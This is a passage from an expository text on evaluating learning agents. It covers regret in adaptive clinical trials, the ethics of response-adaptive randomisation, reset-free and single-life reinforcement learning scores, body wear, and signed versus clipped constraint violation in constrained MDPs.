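The proof relies on the chance that the best treatment fails in its first few patients. A method with low cumulative regret has to abandon a failing treatment after a few patients, because each further patient would add to the regret. If the best treatment has a success rate of 0.5, it fails in all of its first five patients about 3% of the time. A method that gives up after five straight failures would then stop using it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. A method that gives up after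 ten straight failures makes this mistake 0.1% of the time, but it gives bad treatments to more patients.

Some methods might recommend a treatment that has never worked. To cover these, Bubeck and colleagues suppose that the worst treatment has also failed every time. The best and the worst then look identical, so averaged over both ways of numbering them, any method misses the best one at least half the time. This step needs a third treatment, because if there were only two and both kept failing, the method would have nothing better to switch to and could keep testing both. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a trial of two treatments. The first step still applies to two, provided the method doesn't recommend a treatment that has only failed over one that has sometimes worked.

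The cumulative regret of the best possible methods grows logarithmically in $n$. Putting $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$ into the theorem gives a floor on the expected simple regret of the form $n^{-D}$, so doubling the number of patients lowers the floor only by a constant factor. If the researchers instead split the patients equally and recommend the treatment with the best results, the expected simple regret shrinks exponentially in $n$, but the cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$.

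Bubeck and colleagues also analyse a method with a setting, $\alpha$, that controls how long it keeps testing treatments with poor results. The ceiling on its cumulative regret grows roughly like $\alpha \ln n$. If the researchers recommend the treatment they used most, the ceiling on simple regret shrinks like $n^{-2(\alpha - 1)}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 2 increases the ceiling on cumulative regret by only about a third, but it gives a much stronger guarantee about the final choice, because the ceiling on simple regret goes from the order of $1/n$ to $1/n^2$.

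These results all concern large $n$, so the theorem can't be used to predict what happens with 20 patients, or even 150. Bubeck and colleagues found that in small and medium-sized trials, methods designed for low cumulative regret can end with a better recommendation than splitting patients equally between treatments.

### How many patients come afterwards

A trial matters to more people than those who take part in it. Berry credits Anscombe and Colton with the idea of a patient horizon, $N$, which is the number of people with the disease who will need treatment during the trial or after it. If everyone after the trial receives the recommended treatment, the expected number of successes lost is

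$$\text{total loss} = \mathbb{E}\,R_n + (N - n)\,\mathbb{E}\,r_n .$$

The first term is the harm done by learning during the trial, and the second is the later harm from having learned too little. Accepting more harm during the trial reduces the later harm by an amount that depends on $N$.

Take the treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3 again. A trial splits $n$ patients equally, and the treatment with more successes then goes to the remaining $N - n$. The trial loses $0.1n$ successes, because half its patients have a success rate that is 0.2 too low. By the normal approximation, the chance that the worse treatment wins is

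$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.2}{\sqrt{0.92/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $0.92/n$ is the variance of the difference between the two observed success rates.

| Patients in the trial | Chance that the worse treatment wins | Lost in the trial | Lost afterwards, N = 200 | Total, N = 200 | Lost afterwards, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
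| 20 | 17.6% | 2 | 6 | 8 | 350 | 352 |
| 200 | 0.16% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 |

If only 200 people will ever need treatment, a trial that includes all of them loses 20 successes and leaves nobody to benefit from the answer. A trial of 20 is much better, even though it leads to the wrong choice of treatment about one time in six. If 10,000 people will need treatment, the trial of 20 loses 352 successes and the trial of 200 loses only 23. The two trials are equally good when $N$ is about 540.

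The best trial size is about 40 patients for $N = 200$ and about 190 for $N = 10{,}000$, so a population fifty times larger justifies a trial about five times larger. Real researchers can't calculate the best size in advance because they don't know the success rates, but it still depends on $N$, for the same reason that the ranking of agents A and B depended on how many episodes were counted. Counting only the patients treated during the trial favours the small trial whatever the size of $N$, while counting only those treated afterwards favours the large one.

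The same calculation applies to each patient within a trial. Villar and colleagues describe index rules, which give every treatment a score and assign the next patient to the treatment with the highest score. The score is the treatment's estimated success rate plus a bonus for the information another patient's result would add. Suppose one treatment has had 5 successes and 5 failures, and another 1 success and 2 failures. Villar and colleagues start each treatment's count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimated success rates are 0.5 and 0.4.

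| Patients still to treat | Score of the well-tested treatment | Score of the little-tested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.638 | 0.655 |
| 40 | 0.6075 | 0.6067 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

With 80 patients left, the next one receives the treatment that looks worse, because the result can guide the treatment of the other 79. By the time 40 are left, the choice has just switched to the treatment that looks better. The last patient receives whichever treatment looks best, since there are no later patients to benefit from the result.

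### Patient benefit against statistical power

Doctors and regulators usually want to know more than which treatment did better in a trial before they change how patients are treated. A trial's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the new treatment really is better. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients 10,000 times, with success rates of 0.3 for the standard treatment and 0.5 for the new one. They chose 148 because splitting that many patients equally between the treatments gives a power of about 80%, a conventional target, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

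Among the rules they compared, "current belief" always picks the treatment with the highest estimated success rate. Thompson sampling assigns treatments at random, but is more likely to choose a treatment when there is stronger evidence that it is the best. The Gittins index is the score described above, calculated for an endless stream of patients in which each patient counts 1% less than the one before.

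| Rule | Power | Patients on the better treatment | Successes among 148 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 80.9% | 50% | 59.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 79.5% | 69% | 64.9 |
| Current belief | 22.8% | 78% | 67.8 |
| Gittins index | 36.4% | 86% | 70.2 |
| Better treatment for everyone | – | 100% | 74.0 |

The Gittins index gains 11 successes over equal randomisation and comes within 4 of the maximum, but it loses more than half of the statistical power. On average it gives the standard treatment to only 19 patients, too few for a reliable comparison. It also biases the results, because when patients on the standard treatment do badly by chance, the rule stops assigning it and no later patients can bring its observed success rate back up. The observed rate averaged 0.23, below the true rate of 0.3, which exaggerates the new treatment's advantage.

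"Current belief" does worse than the Gittins index on all three measures. It never gives a patient the treatment that looks worse, even to learn more about it, so it sometimes settles permanently on the wrong one, which harms the trial's own patients. This happened in 17.3% of simulated trials, compared with 0.35% for the Gittins index.

The figure of 0.35% also shows that a rule with low power can still make a good final choice. The Gittins rule nearly always ended up using the better treatment, but it seldom produced enough evidence to prove that treatment was better. If 148 patients were split equally, the worse treatment would come out ahead about 0.6% of the time by the normal approximation. At this trial size, the rule with the lower cumulative regret therefore made at least as good a final choice as the equal split, which is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' warning about moderate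 $n$.

If a trial finds no significant result, later patients lose little as long as doctors still switch to whichever treatment the trial ended up using. They lose more if doctors adopt the new treatment only after a significant result and nobody repeats the trial. In that case, the Gittins design leads to adoption 36.4% of the time and equal randomisation 80.9% of the time, so the Gittins design loses 0.089 successes per later patient. After about 124 later patients, these losses cancel the 11 successes it gained in the trial. For Thompson sampling this takes about 2,000 later patients, because it gives up so little statistical power, although its test also gave false positives slightly more often (6.6% against 5.2%).

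The conflict weakens further when there are more treatments to compare. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 423 patients with a standard treatment and three new ones, only one of which was better (a success rate of 0.5, against 0.3 for the others). Equal randomisation had a power of 81.4% and produced 148 successes. Thompson sampling did better on both measures, with 88.4% and 172, because it moved patients away from the two new treatments that were no better than the standard. Villar and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that reserves one patient in four for the standard treatment and assigns the rest by the Gittins index, which had a power of 92.5% and produced 182 successes. Equal randomisation keeps assigning many patients to treatments that have already done badly, so some of its cost during learning contributes very little to identifying the better treatment.

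Better statistical tests can recover some of the power that adaptive designs lose in two-treatment trials. In a binary-outcome example in *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests* (2026), equal randomisation had 97 successes and a power of 88.5%, while an adaptive design had 106 successes but a power of 60.6% under a standard test. A test based on the trial's own allocation probabilities raised the adaptive design's power to 67.4%. In another example, with a time-to-event outcome, a tuned version of the design gave 80% of patients the better treatment and had a power of 86.6%, compared with 87.2% for equal randomisation.

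### The dispute over adaptive allocation

Response-adaptive randomisation changes the odds of assigning each treatment as a trial's results come in. In 2015 Villar and colleagues wrote that bandit methods had yet to find a real application in a trial. Ten years later Berry counted scores of trials with bandit-inspired designs and described fifteen. Such trials are still a small minority, and Wilson, Julious and colleagues found that uptake of response-adaptive randomisation lags behind that of other adaptive designs (*Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, 2025). One reason is a long argument over whether the method is ethical.

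Berry, who works for a trial-design consultancy as well as a university, argues that treating patients well in a trial matters as much as treating patients well afterwards. As results accumulate, some treatments will be doing better than others. Researchers in a conventional trial avoid the dilemma this creates by keeping the results from themselves, which Berry considers unethical in itself. But he thinks the best design depends on how common the disease is, so he doesn't ask every trial to minimise the harm to its own participants. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and he accepts that randomising hundreds or even thousands of patients may be close to the best design. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there, so he would give each new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement.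 His position follows from the formula for total loss, because $N$ is large for coronary artery disease and tiny for Tay–Sachs.

In a 2026 commentary quoted in *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), the biostatistician Colin Begg described response-adaptive randomisation as "explicitly unethical". According to *Rejoinder*, his argument rests on equipoise, the uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Equipoise is the usual justification for assigning treatments by chance. The objection is that once a trial moves the odds from 50:50 to 70:30, its design favours one treatment, yet three patients in ten still receive the other.

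Baas and colleagues answer that equipoise never required experts to be evenly divided. If 40% of experts favour a treatment, those experts may ethically prescribe it to all their patients, so it can't be wrong to give other patients some chance of receiving it. This is a good reply to the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves, but it doesn't explain why a patient should accept a 70% chance of the favoured treatment when a doctor outside the trial could simply prescribe it.

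Sim (2019) similarly argues in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that adaptive allocation is only a partial response to the evidence, because some patients still receive the inferior treatment, and that its justification lies in total harms and benefits. Lower cumulative regret means that fewer patients receive the inferior treatment, but each one who does loses as much as before. Equal randomisation faces at least as great a difficulty, since it would assign five patients in ten to the inferior treatment on the same evidence. Sim's objection counts against continuing to randomise once the evidence favours one treatment, whatever the allocation odds.

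The practical objection seems stronger for trials of two treatments. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a guide from October 2025, concludes that fixed or only slightly adaptive allocation may be preferable for them, because better outcomes for individual participants can require a larger trial. Suppose two treatments have success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a trial gives four patients in five the better one throughout. It needs about 219 patients to be as precise as a trial that splits 148 patients equally. The number of patients on the worse treatment falls from 74 to 44, but total failures rise from about 89 to 118.

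The two designs therefore rank differently by cumulative cost and by regret. The larger trial has more failures in total, but its 71 extra patients were already ill and needed treatment anyway, and some of them would not have recovered on any treatment. Regret subtracts those unavoidable failures, and it is lower in the larger trial (8.8, compared with 14.8 in the smaller one). Regret is the better measure here, unless the larger trial takes longer and delays an effective treatment for everyone else.

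An equal split also gives participants no protection if the trial fails to answer its question. In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers choose the size of a fixed trial by guessing the size and variability of the effect. If they guess badly, participants bear the risks and the trial produces little information to help later patients. This happened on a large scale with the small, uncoordinated studies of the COVID-19 pandemic. Benefits to later patients can offset harm during learning only if the trial can produce an answer. Baas and colleagues recommend planning in advance to enlarge a trial if early data show that the guesses were wrong.

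### From patients to people near a learning machine

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that learns among people. If a developer trains one robot in a real building and copies its policy to 10,000 others, any mistake left in the policy will recur in all of them. Accepting more harm during training can then reduce total harm, as it did in the trial of 200 patients. If each robot has to learn its own building from scratch, what it learns benefits only the people in that building, so $N$ is small and learning can justify only a little harm.

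The comparison is weaker for the actions the agent tries. Experts have examined both treatments before a trial begins, and *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* states that clinical equipoise forbids giving any participant less than competent care. The worse treatment in the example still cures 30% of patients. A robot that starts by acting at random has no such minimum standard, and any observer could have ruled out many of its early actions, such as swinging an arm at head height. A machine can also do irreversible harm that changes everything after it, whereas in a bandit problem one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient's situation.

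The two cases also differ in consent. According to *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, the risks to trial participants have to be offset by benefits to future patients, because nobody yet knows whether the treatment will help the participants themselves. The consent process has to make this clear, even when the trial favours the treatment that is doing better. A patient can refuse to take part, but a warehouse worker who refuses to work beside a learning robot risks losing their job, and a visitor may not know that the robot is learning.

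Patients harmed in a trial also have the same disease as those who gain from it. They needed some treatment in any case, and they may benefit from the result if they fall ill again. A bystander whom a robot injures, by contrast, was in no danger before the robot arrived, and the gains go to the developer and to later customers, who may live in another country. The formula for total loss gives the same answer in both cases because it adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. For a learning machine, it is better to report the formula's two terms separately, as harm to people present during learning and harm to later users.

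## A home robot that learns where it works: two ways to score it

A cleaning robot that learns in its owner's home may never be able to stop learning, because furniture moves and people come and go. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers stop learning after the last patient and recommend a treatment. Sharma and colleagues use the robot as a running example in "Autonomous Reinforcement Learning", which concerns agents that learn for long stretches with nobody to put things back after each attempt. The robot's owner might want to know how well it can clean a messy room after some months of practice, or how clean the home has been during those months. The paper defines a separate score for each.

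### The two definitions

Write $a_t$ for the action that the robot's learning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ takes at step $t$, and $\pi_t$ for its current best guess at a good policy. Let $J_D(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a test that begins from a normal starting state, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest such return. Deployed policy evaluation adds up the shortfalls:

$$\mathbb{D}(\mathbb{A}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(J_D(\pi^*) - J_D(\pi_t)\big).$$

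Lower is better. Continuing policy evaluation takes the average reward that the robot actually collects, where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$\mathbb{C}(\mathbb{A}) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here higher is better, and the best guess $\pi_t$ does not appear at all.

The deployed score sums shortfalls along a test curve over the whole of training, so it leaves out the robot's real actions $a_t$. Two robots that produce the same sequence of best guesses get the same deployed score, even if one practises by ramming chairs into a glass door and the other practises in an empty corridor. The score does penalise slow learning, since every step at which the best guess is still poor adds to it. That would suit a manufacturer who may have to ship the current policy at any moment, but not the owner of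 the glass door, because the score doesn't measure damage done during practice.

### What an infinite average leaves out

The continuing score uses the robot's real actions, but the limit removes the learning phase again. Suppose the robot eventually settles at an average reward of $\bar r$ per step, and that learning costs it a total of $L$ in reward compared with that level. Its average over $h$ steps is then

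$$\bar r - \frac{L}{h},$$

and the second term vanishes as $h$ grows. A robot that leaves the kitchen filthy for a year while it learns gets the same score as one that arrives fully trained, provided they end up equally good.

Control theorists know this problem well. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) notes that the long-run average "overlooks transients", or what happens before a system settles down. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that this criterion conflicts with ordinary economics, in which gains now are usually worth more than gains later. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) calls it "underselective" because it can't distinguish policies that differ only in their early rewards. These papers deal with fixed policies, but the same arithmetic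 applies to a learning phase.

Their usual remedy, bias optimality, subtracts the long-run average from each step's cost and adds up the differences. If agent A from the ten-episode example stays at a cost of 0 for ever, its long-run average is 0, the same as that of an agent that never does anything unsafe. The sums are 70 for A and 0 for the other agent, so the learning phase counts again, but only as a tie-breaker. Any improvement in the long-run average, however small, outweighs any finite amount of harm done while learning.

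The infinite average is unaffected by the robot's first months in the home, but it does reflect losses that recur whenever the home changes. If the family rearranges the furniture every $m$ steps and the robot loses $L$ in reward each time it readjusts, its average is permanently lower by $L/m$.

In practice, Sharma and colleagues compute the average over a finite training run, which does include the learning phase. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, define continuing tasks as those in which all rewards matter. But they chose which settings of each algorithm to report based on final performance, measured as the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of runs that mostly lasted 3 million steps.

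### With cost in place of reward

Both definitions use only reward. In the mug task that Sharma and colleagues built, the robot earns 1 when the mug is on the right coaster and 0 otherwise, even if it has knocked over other things. A low average reward over the robot's life therefore means that the home stayed messy, but it doesn't measure damage.

If cost replaces reward, the continuing score becomes a long-run cost rate, which over a finite lifetime is Safety Gym's cost rate. The deployed score becomes the sum of the amounts by which test costs exceed the cost of a benchmark policy. This sum still omits everything the robot did during practice. Its terms can also be negative, which was impossible with reward because no policy beats the best one. A policy that does nothing can cost less than a benchmark policy that has to clean, and its negative terms offset the positive terms of dangerous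 policies.

A designer can also set a penalty for a particular harm and subtract it from the reward. *RVI-SAC* (2024) does this for walking robots, applying a penalty each time the robot falls and has to start again. Wan and colleagues subtracted 10 for each fall or flip and compared the resulting policies with those of agents trained in ordinary episodes. The agents trained with the penalty collected more reward overall by falling more often. Raising the penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes increased total reward. In effect, the robot can accept a fall when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. That is acceptable if the penalty reflects the full harm, as it might when a cleaning robot caught in cables needs its owner to put it back on the dock, but not if the robot falls on a child.

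### Practising or doing the job

Sharma and colleagues write that an algorithm can typically optimise only one of their two scores. Their best example is a robot learning to close a door. Once the door is shut, the robot has to open it to practise again, and it earns no reward while the door is open. A robot that maximises reward over its lifetime therefore has little reason to reopen the door, so it may never get good at closing it. A cleaning robot has the same problem, because it would have to make a mess to practise.

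They regard the continuing score as the ideal for agents that keep working in changing surroundings. They recommend the deployed score when a task takes many attempts to learn and nobody is available to reset things between attempts, because it rewards a robot for setting up its own practice. The continuing score becomes realistic if either condition is relaxed. A robot whose earlier training lets it adapt in a few tries may need only a few resets. In a waste-sorting plant, the next item arrives by itself, so the robot can learn on the job.

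This advice is sensible for getting a robot to learn but poor for safety, because a learning robot would do the most damage when it makes many attempts with nobody watching. If the robot practices in somebody's home, the recommended score doesn't count that damage.

### The EARL benchmark

Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a set of six simulated tasks, to compare methods on both scores. A gripper moves a mug between coasters, one robot arm closes a door, and another inserts a peg. Another robot operates kitchen appliances and cupboards, a four-fingered hand picks up a light bulb, and the small four-legged robot Minitaur walks to specified positions in a pen. EARL resets the environment every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, rather than every 100 to 1,000 as in ordinary experiments. On a real robot, EARL's schedule would mean a person resetting the scene every few hours or days.

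They tested four methods under these conditions. Naïve RL is a standard learner left to run. FBRL alternates between doing the task and returning to the start, while R3L alternates between doing the task and seeking out unfamiliar states. VaPRL generates a sequence of easier goals to train on. It needs demonstrations, so they ran it on only three tasks. The results below, from 2021, cover three of the six tasks and are averaged over five seeds. The final test is the return of the finished policy, with a maximum of 1 for the mug and the door. The lifetime figure is the average reward per step of training.

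| Method | Mug, final test | Mug, lifetime | Door, final test | Door, lifetime | Minitaur, final test | Minitaur, lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve RL | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 | −1,041 | −18.2 |
| FBRL | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 | −986 | −22.1 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 | −186 | −1.1 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 | – | – |

The methods rank differently under the two measures. On the mug task, R3L produced a far better final policy than naïve RL but collected about a twelfth as much reward during training. On the door task, naïve RL earned the reward on 37% of its training steps but never closed the door in the final tests. Sharma and colleagues explain that naïve RL has an incentive to reach the goal and stay there. FBRL passed every final test and earned slightly less reward than naïve RL during training, but with standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08,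 the difference in lifetime reward could easily be chance.

The results give less support to the stronger claim that an algorithm can optimise only one score. R3L was best on both scores for Minitaur and for the light bulb. VaPRL had the best lifetime score on the door, and its finished policy was close to the best. Sharma and colleagues observe that aiming for a good finished policy can also raise lifetime reward. An algorithm that never learns the task does badly on both scores.

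Practice without resets made policies less dependent on where they started. Sharma and colleagues took finished policies for the mug task and started them from random positions instead of the usual ones. The policy of a learner that had received frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, FBRL's lost 14.3% and VaPRL's lost 2%. Learning without resets had taken FBRL and VaPRL into unusual situations, and some of the experience that lowered their reward in training apparently made their policies more reliable later.

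These results are out of date as a ranking of methods. On the peg task, none of the four methods scored above 0.02 in the final test, while the learner with frequent resets scored a perfect 1. Three years later, *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reported a method that matched or beat frequent resets on both the peg and the door, again in separate tests. Irreversible mistakes remain an unsolved problem. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) found that agents without resets get permanently stuck more often as more mistakes become irreversible.

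### When there is no test phase

Using the deployed score assumes that practice ends before the real job begins. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject that assumption for agents that keep learning. They argue that all of such an agent's past experience is training and all its future experience is testing, so researchers should judge its behaviour rather than a finished policy. They also doubt that anyone can measure expected return in the real world, because that would require repeatedly resetting the world to its starting state.

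Their alternative is a form of regret. At each step, they compare the return the agent can expect over the next stretch of time with what it could expect if it changed its policy in some fixed way from then on. They average the differences over all steps and require the average to approach zero. An advantage is that this judges the agent in situations it actually meets. But both sides of each comparison share the same past, so past losses cancel out. If a robot flooded the kitchen yesterday, the alternative it is compared with today also starts in a flooded kitchen, so only the steps shortly before the flood count against the robot. And since the average only has to approach zero in the long run, a finite learning phase again doesn't affect whether the agent meets the requirement.

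Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure can't rank two agents, because each agent's choices lead it into different situations. The measure can indicate whether one robot is adapting well to its own home. A buyer choosing between two robots would need another measure, such as each robot's total reward and total cost over a stated period in similar homes.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) say that a proper test of a continually learning agent would give it one uninterrupted life, in which it learns throughout, with no resets and no announcement that its task has changed. EARL still resets its robots occasionally. Meinert and colleagues also object to tuning an agent's settings over several complete lifetimes, because an agent with one life could not have the information those extra lifetimes provide.

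### One life

In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study what they call single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to complete a task once, without help. Their example is a robot retrieving an object from a collapsed building. The robot has experience of the building from before the disaster, but not of the rubble. Its life ends when it completes the task, so there are no later episodes in which a final policy could perform better. Chen and colleagues score each life by the number of steps it takes, which is equivalent to a cost of 1 per step until the task is done. Wasted steps count equally whether they come early or late, but the score doesn't include any damage the robot does along the way.

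Chen and colleagues gave each method ten lives on each of four simulated tasks, with each life limited to 200,000 steps. In one task, a moving point had to reach a target in a side wind that was absent from its earlier training. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the earlier training, succeeded in one life out of ten. Their own method, QWALE, which steers the agent towards situations that resemble the most promising ones in its earlier data, succeeded in eight.

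In a version of EARL's mug task, which method looks better depends on whether the lives are summarised by mean or median. QWALE took a mean of 44,400 steps, compared with 61,500 for an imitation method called GAIL-sa, but its median was 8,900 steps, compared with 2,400 for GAIL-sa. GAIL-sa was usually quicker, but it failed in three lives out of ten, while QWALE failed in one. The means also depend on the cutoff, because each failed life counts as 200,000 steps even if the robot would never have finished. For a rescue robot with one attempt, the failure rate is probably the most useful measure.

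Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake. A body that wears out breaks this assumption.

### One body

In September 2026, Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studied agents that spend their whole working life in a single body and don't know how fast it wears. If $M_t$ is the body's condition, $d(a_t, M_t)$ the strain of the work it does and $\kappa$ its resistance to wear, then

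$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \frac{d(a_t, M_t)}{\kappa}.$$

The agent never observes $\kappa$. Two bodies with resistances $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ that do the same work differ in condition by approximately

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa_2} - \frac{1}{\kappa_1}\Big)\sum_{u<t} d(a_u, M_u).$$

This difference is zero before the agent does any work and grows only as strain accumulates. The agent can therefore learn how fragile its body is only by wearing it out.

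Maass's agent receives an artificial pain signal that rises with the activity causing the wear, and it records the signal for each activity. Its parameters stay fixed for life, so all its adaptation comes from this record. Each year, it chooses the most productive mix of work that keeps the recorded pain below a ceiling, without trying to estimate $\kappa$.

The main experiment simulates the knees of 2,000 floor layers from age 16 to 65. A career ends early when the knee can no longer support half of a healthy worker's output. Maass repeated the same simulated life for each worker under different rules and recorded the damage over the whole career.

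| Rule | Age at which work ends | Career output | Cartilage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no pain signal | 55.2 | 33.7 | 0.227 |
| Pain signal without memory | 56.2 | 34.3 | 0.223 |
| Pain signal with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.205 |
| Gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 | 0.188 |

Compared with working at full effort, the signal and memory together added 4.4 years of work and reduced cartilage loss by about a tenth. None of the bodies had a shorter career and 69.3% had a longer one, although 23.1% produced less in total. Memory accounted for most of the gain. Without it, the agent went back to heavy work whenever the pain faded, an average of 6.6 times per career.

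Final-episode performance would be almost useless here. Learning normally makes a robot perform best at the end, but wear reduces what its body can do by then, and any robot whose working life ends early stops just after its output has fallen below the same threshold. Damage also shortens the lifetime, so the evaluator no longer chooses its length. This affects the scoring of harm to others too, because a robot that wrecks itself in its first week stops adding to its cumulative cost and may have a lower total than one that works carefully for ten years. Evaluators have to read the total alongside the robot's years of service and the work it did.

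All of these results come from simulation, and the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Working gently from the first day gave longer careers and less damage than the pain signal with memory, but somewhat less output. Maass excludes gentle work as a baseline because a new worker doesn't know which work is gentlest, but a robot's designer often would. Training across a population of bodies can supply much of the same knowledge. For an agent trained that way, the pain signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output. Memory doesn't always help either. A care robot whose signal already covered every activity served 323 months with the signal alone and about 34 fewer with memory added.

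The result reversed when Maass limited kneeling for every body. The signal and memory then shortened careers by about a year on average, and 43.6% of bodies lost time. Maass doesn't adopt this version as the main result because the limit was set at the amount of kneeling observed in real floor layers, who already protect themselves when their knees hurt. The reversal is still a useful warning for anyone designing a home robot, because a load limit set before the robot starts work can protect it without the robot first having to wear down to show where the limit should be.

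## Learning under a budget: when safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

A CMDP has a budget that the designer sets in advance, like a load limit for a robot's joints. An agent that starts out not knowing how its actions change the environment or what they cost can't tell which policies will keep to that budget. Theorists mostly accept that the agent will sometimes exceed it, and they study how fast the regret in reward and the cumulative constraint violation grow during learning. A method succeeds if both totals are sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

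Both totals are lifetime measures, but researchers define the violation in two ways. Under one definition, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, so an agent can exceed its budget in every second episode forever and still have a total of zero.

### Signed and clipped violation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the two forms side by side. Let $\bar C_k$ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and $d$ the budget. Then

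$$\text{signed violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\bar C_k - d), \qquad \text{clipped violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; \bar C_k - d).$$

The signed form lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, an effect Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations". The clipped form prevents this by adding up only each episode's excess cost. Some papers sum the signed values and clip only the total, replacing it with zero if it is negative.

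Agents A and B show the difference. If we treat their episode costs as expected costs and set the budget at 5, A exceeds the budget by 25, 15 and 5 in its first three episodes and stays within it after that.

| Measure, budget 5 | A, 10 episodes | A, 18 episodes | B, 10 episodes | B, 18 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 20 | −20 | −10 | −18 |
| Signed sum, clipped once at the end | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
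| Sum of each episode's excess | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative cost | 70 | 70 | 40 | 72 |

A's signed sum falls to zero after episode 14, although the three episodes in which it did the damage are unchanged, while its clipped sum stays permanently at 45.

The signed sum is the cumulative cost minus $Kd$, the highest total cost the agent could incur while staying within its budget on average. It therefore ranks agents in the same order as cumulative cost when their runs have the same length and budget. Clipping the sum to 0 once, at the end, removes this ranking among agents that stayed within budget on average. After 18 episodes, A has a slightly lower cumulative cost than B, but both score 0.

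Whether safe episodes should cancel unsafe ones depends on the harm, as with costs below the budget in Safety Gym. The signed sum is fair if every unit of cost does the same damage. If only cost above the budget does harm, a later safe episode can't undo it, and the clipped sum is the right measure.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall and then drives with needless caution in the next episode. The caution doesn't make up for the crash. Cumulative cost would still include the crash, but the signed sum can hide it because each cautious episode adds a negative term.

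Reward regret has the same two forms. A policy that breaks the budget can earn more than the best policy that keeps to it. Its regret is then negative and can offset poor returns in other episodes. In the strictest version of the problem, researchers therefore clip both totals.

### Why a price on cost makes an agent oscillate

Many practical methods for safe learning, including the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, are primal-dual algorithms, which adjust the policy and the penalty for cost in turn. The penalty works as a price: the agent tries to maximise its return minus the price times its cost. If $\lambda_k$ is the price in episode $k$ and $\eta$ is a step size, the price changes by the rule

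$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\bar C_k - d)\big).$$

The penalty per unit of cost rises after an episode whose cost is above the budget and falls after one whose cost is below it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a return of 9 and a cost of 10, or a slow route, with a return of 5 and no cost. With a budget of 5 and a step size of 0.05, the penalty changes by 0.25 after each episode. The robot chooses the fast route whenever the penalty is below 0.4.

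| Episode | Price | Route | Cost | Signed violation so far | Clipped violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | fast | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | slow | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | fast | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | slow | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | fast | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The alternation never ends. After 100 episodes, the signed violation is still 10, while the clipped violation has reached 255.

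The best policy within this budget is to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average return of 7 and an average cost of 5. The average of the robot's policies gets ever closer to this one, which is the standard theoretical guarantee for these algorithms. But each policy the robot uses is either far over the budget or far under it.

Here the robot switches abruptly between two routes. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, but they can still overshoot because the penalty per unit of cost depends on past costs. The penalty rises for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, and then pushes the cost well below it. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training at both extremes of cost than CPO did, which fits this account.

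The price rule also explains why the signed violation looks so good. If the price starts at zero and never has to be cut off there, adding up its changes gives

$$\lambda_{K+1} = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\bar C_k - d).$$

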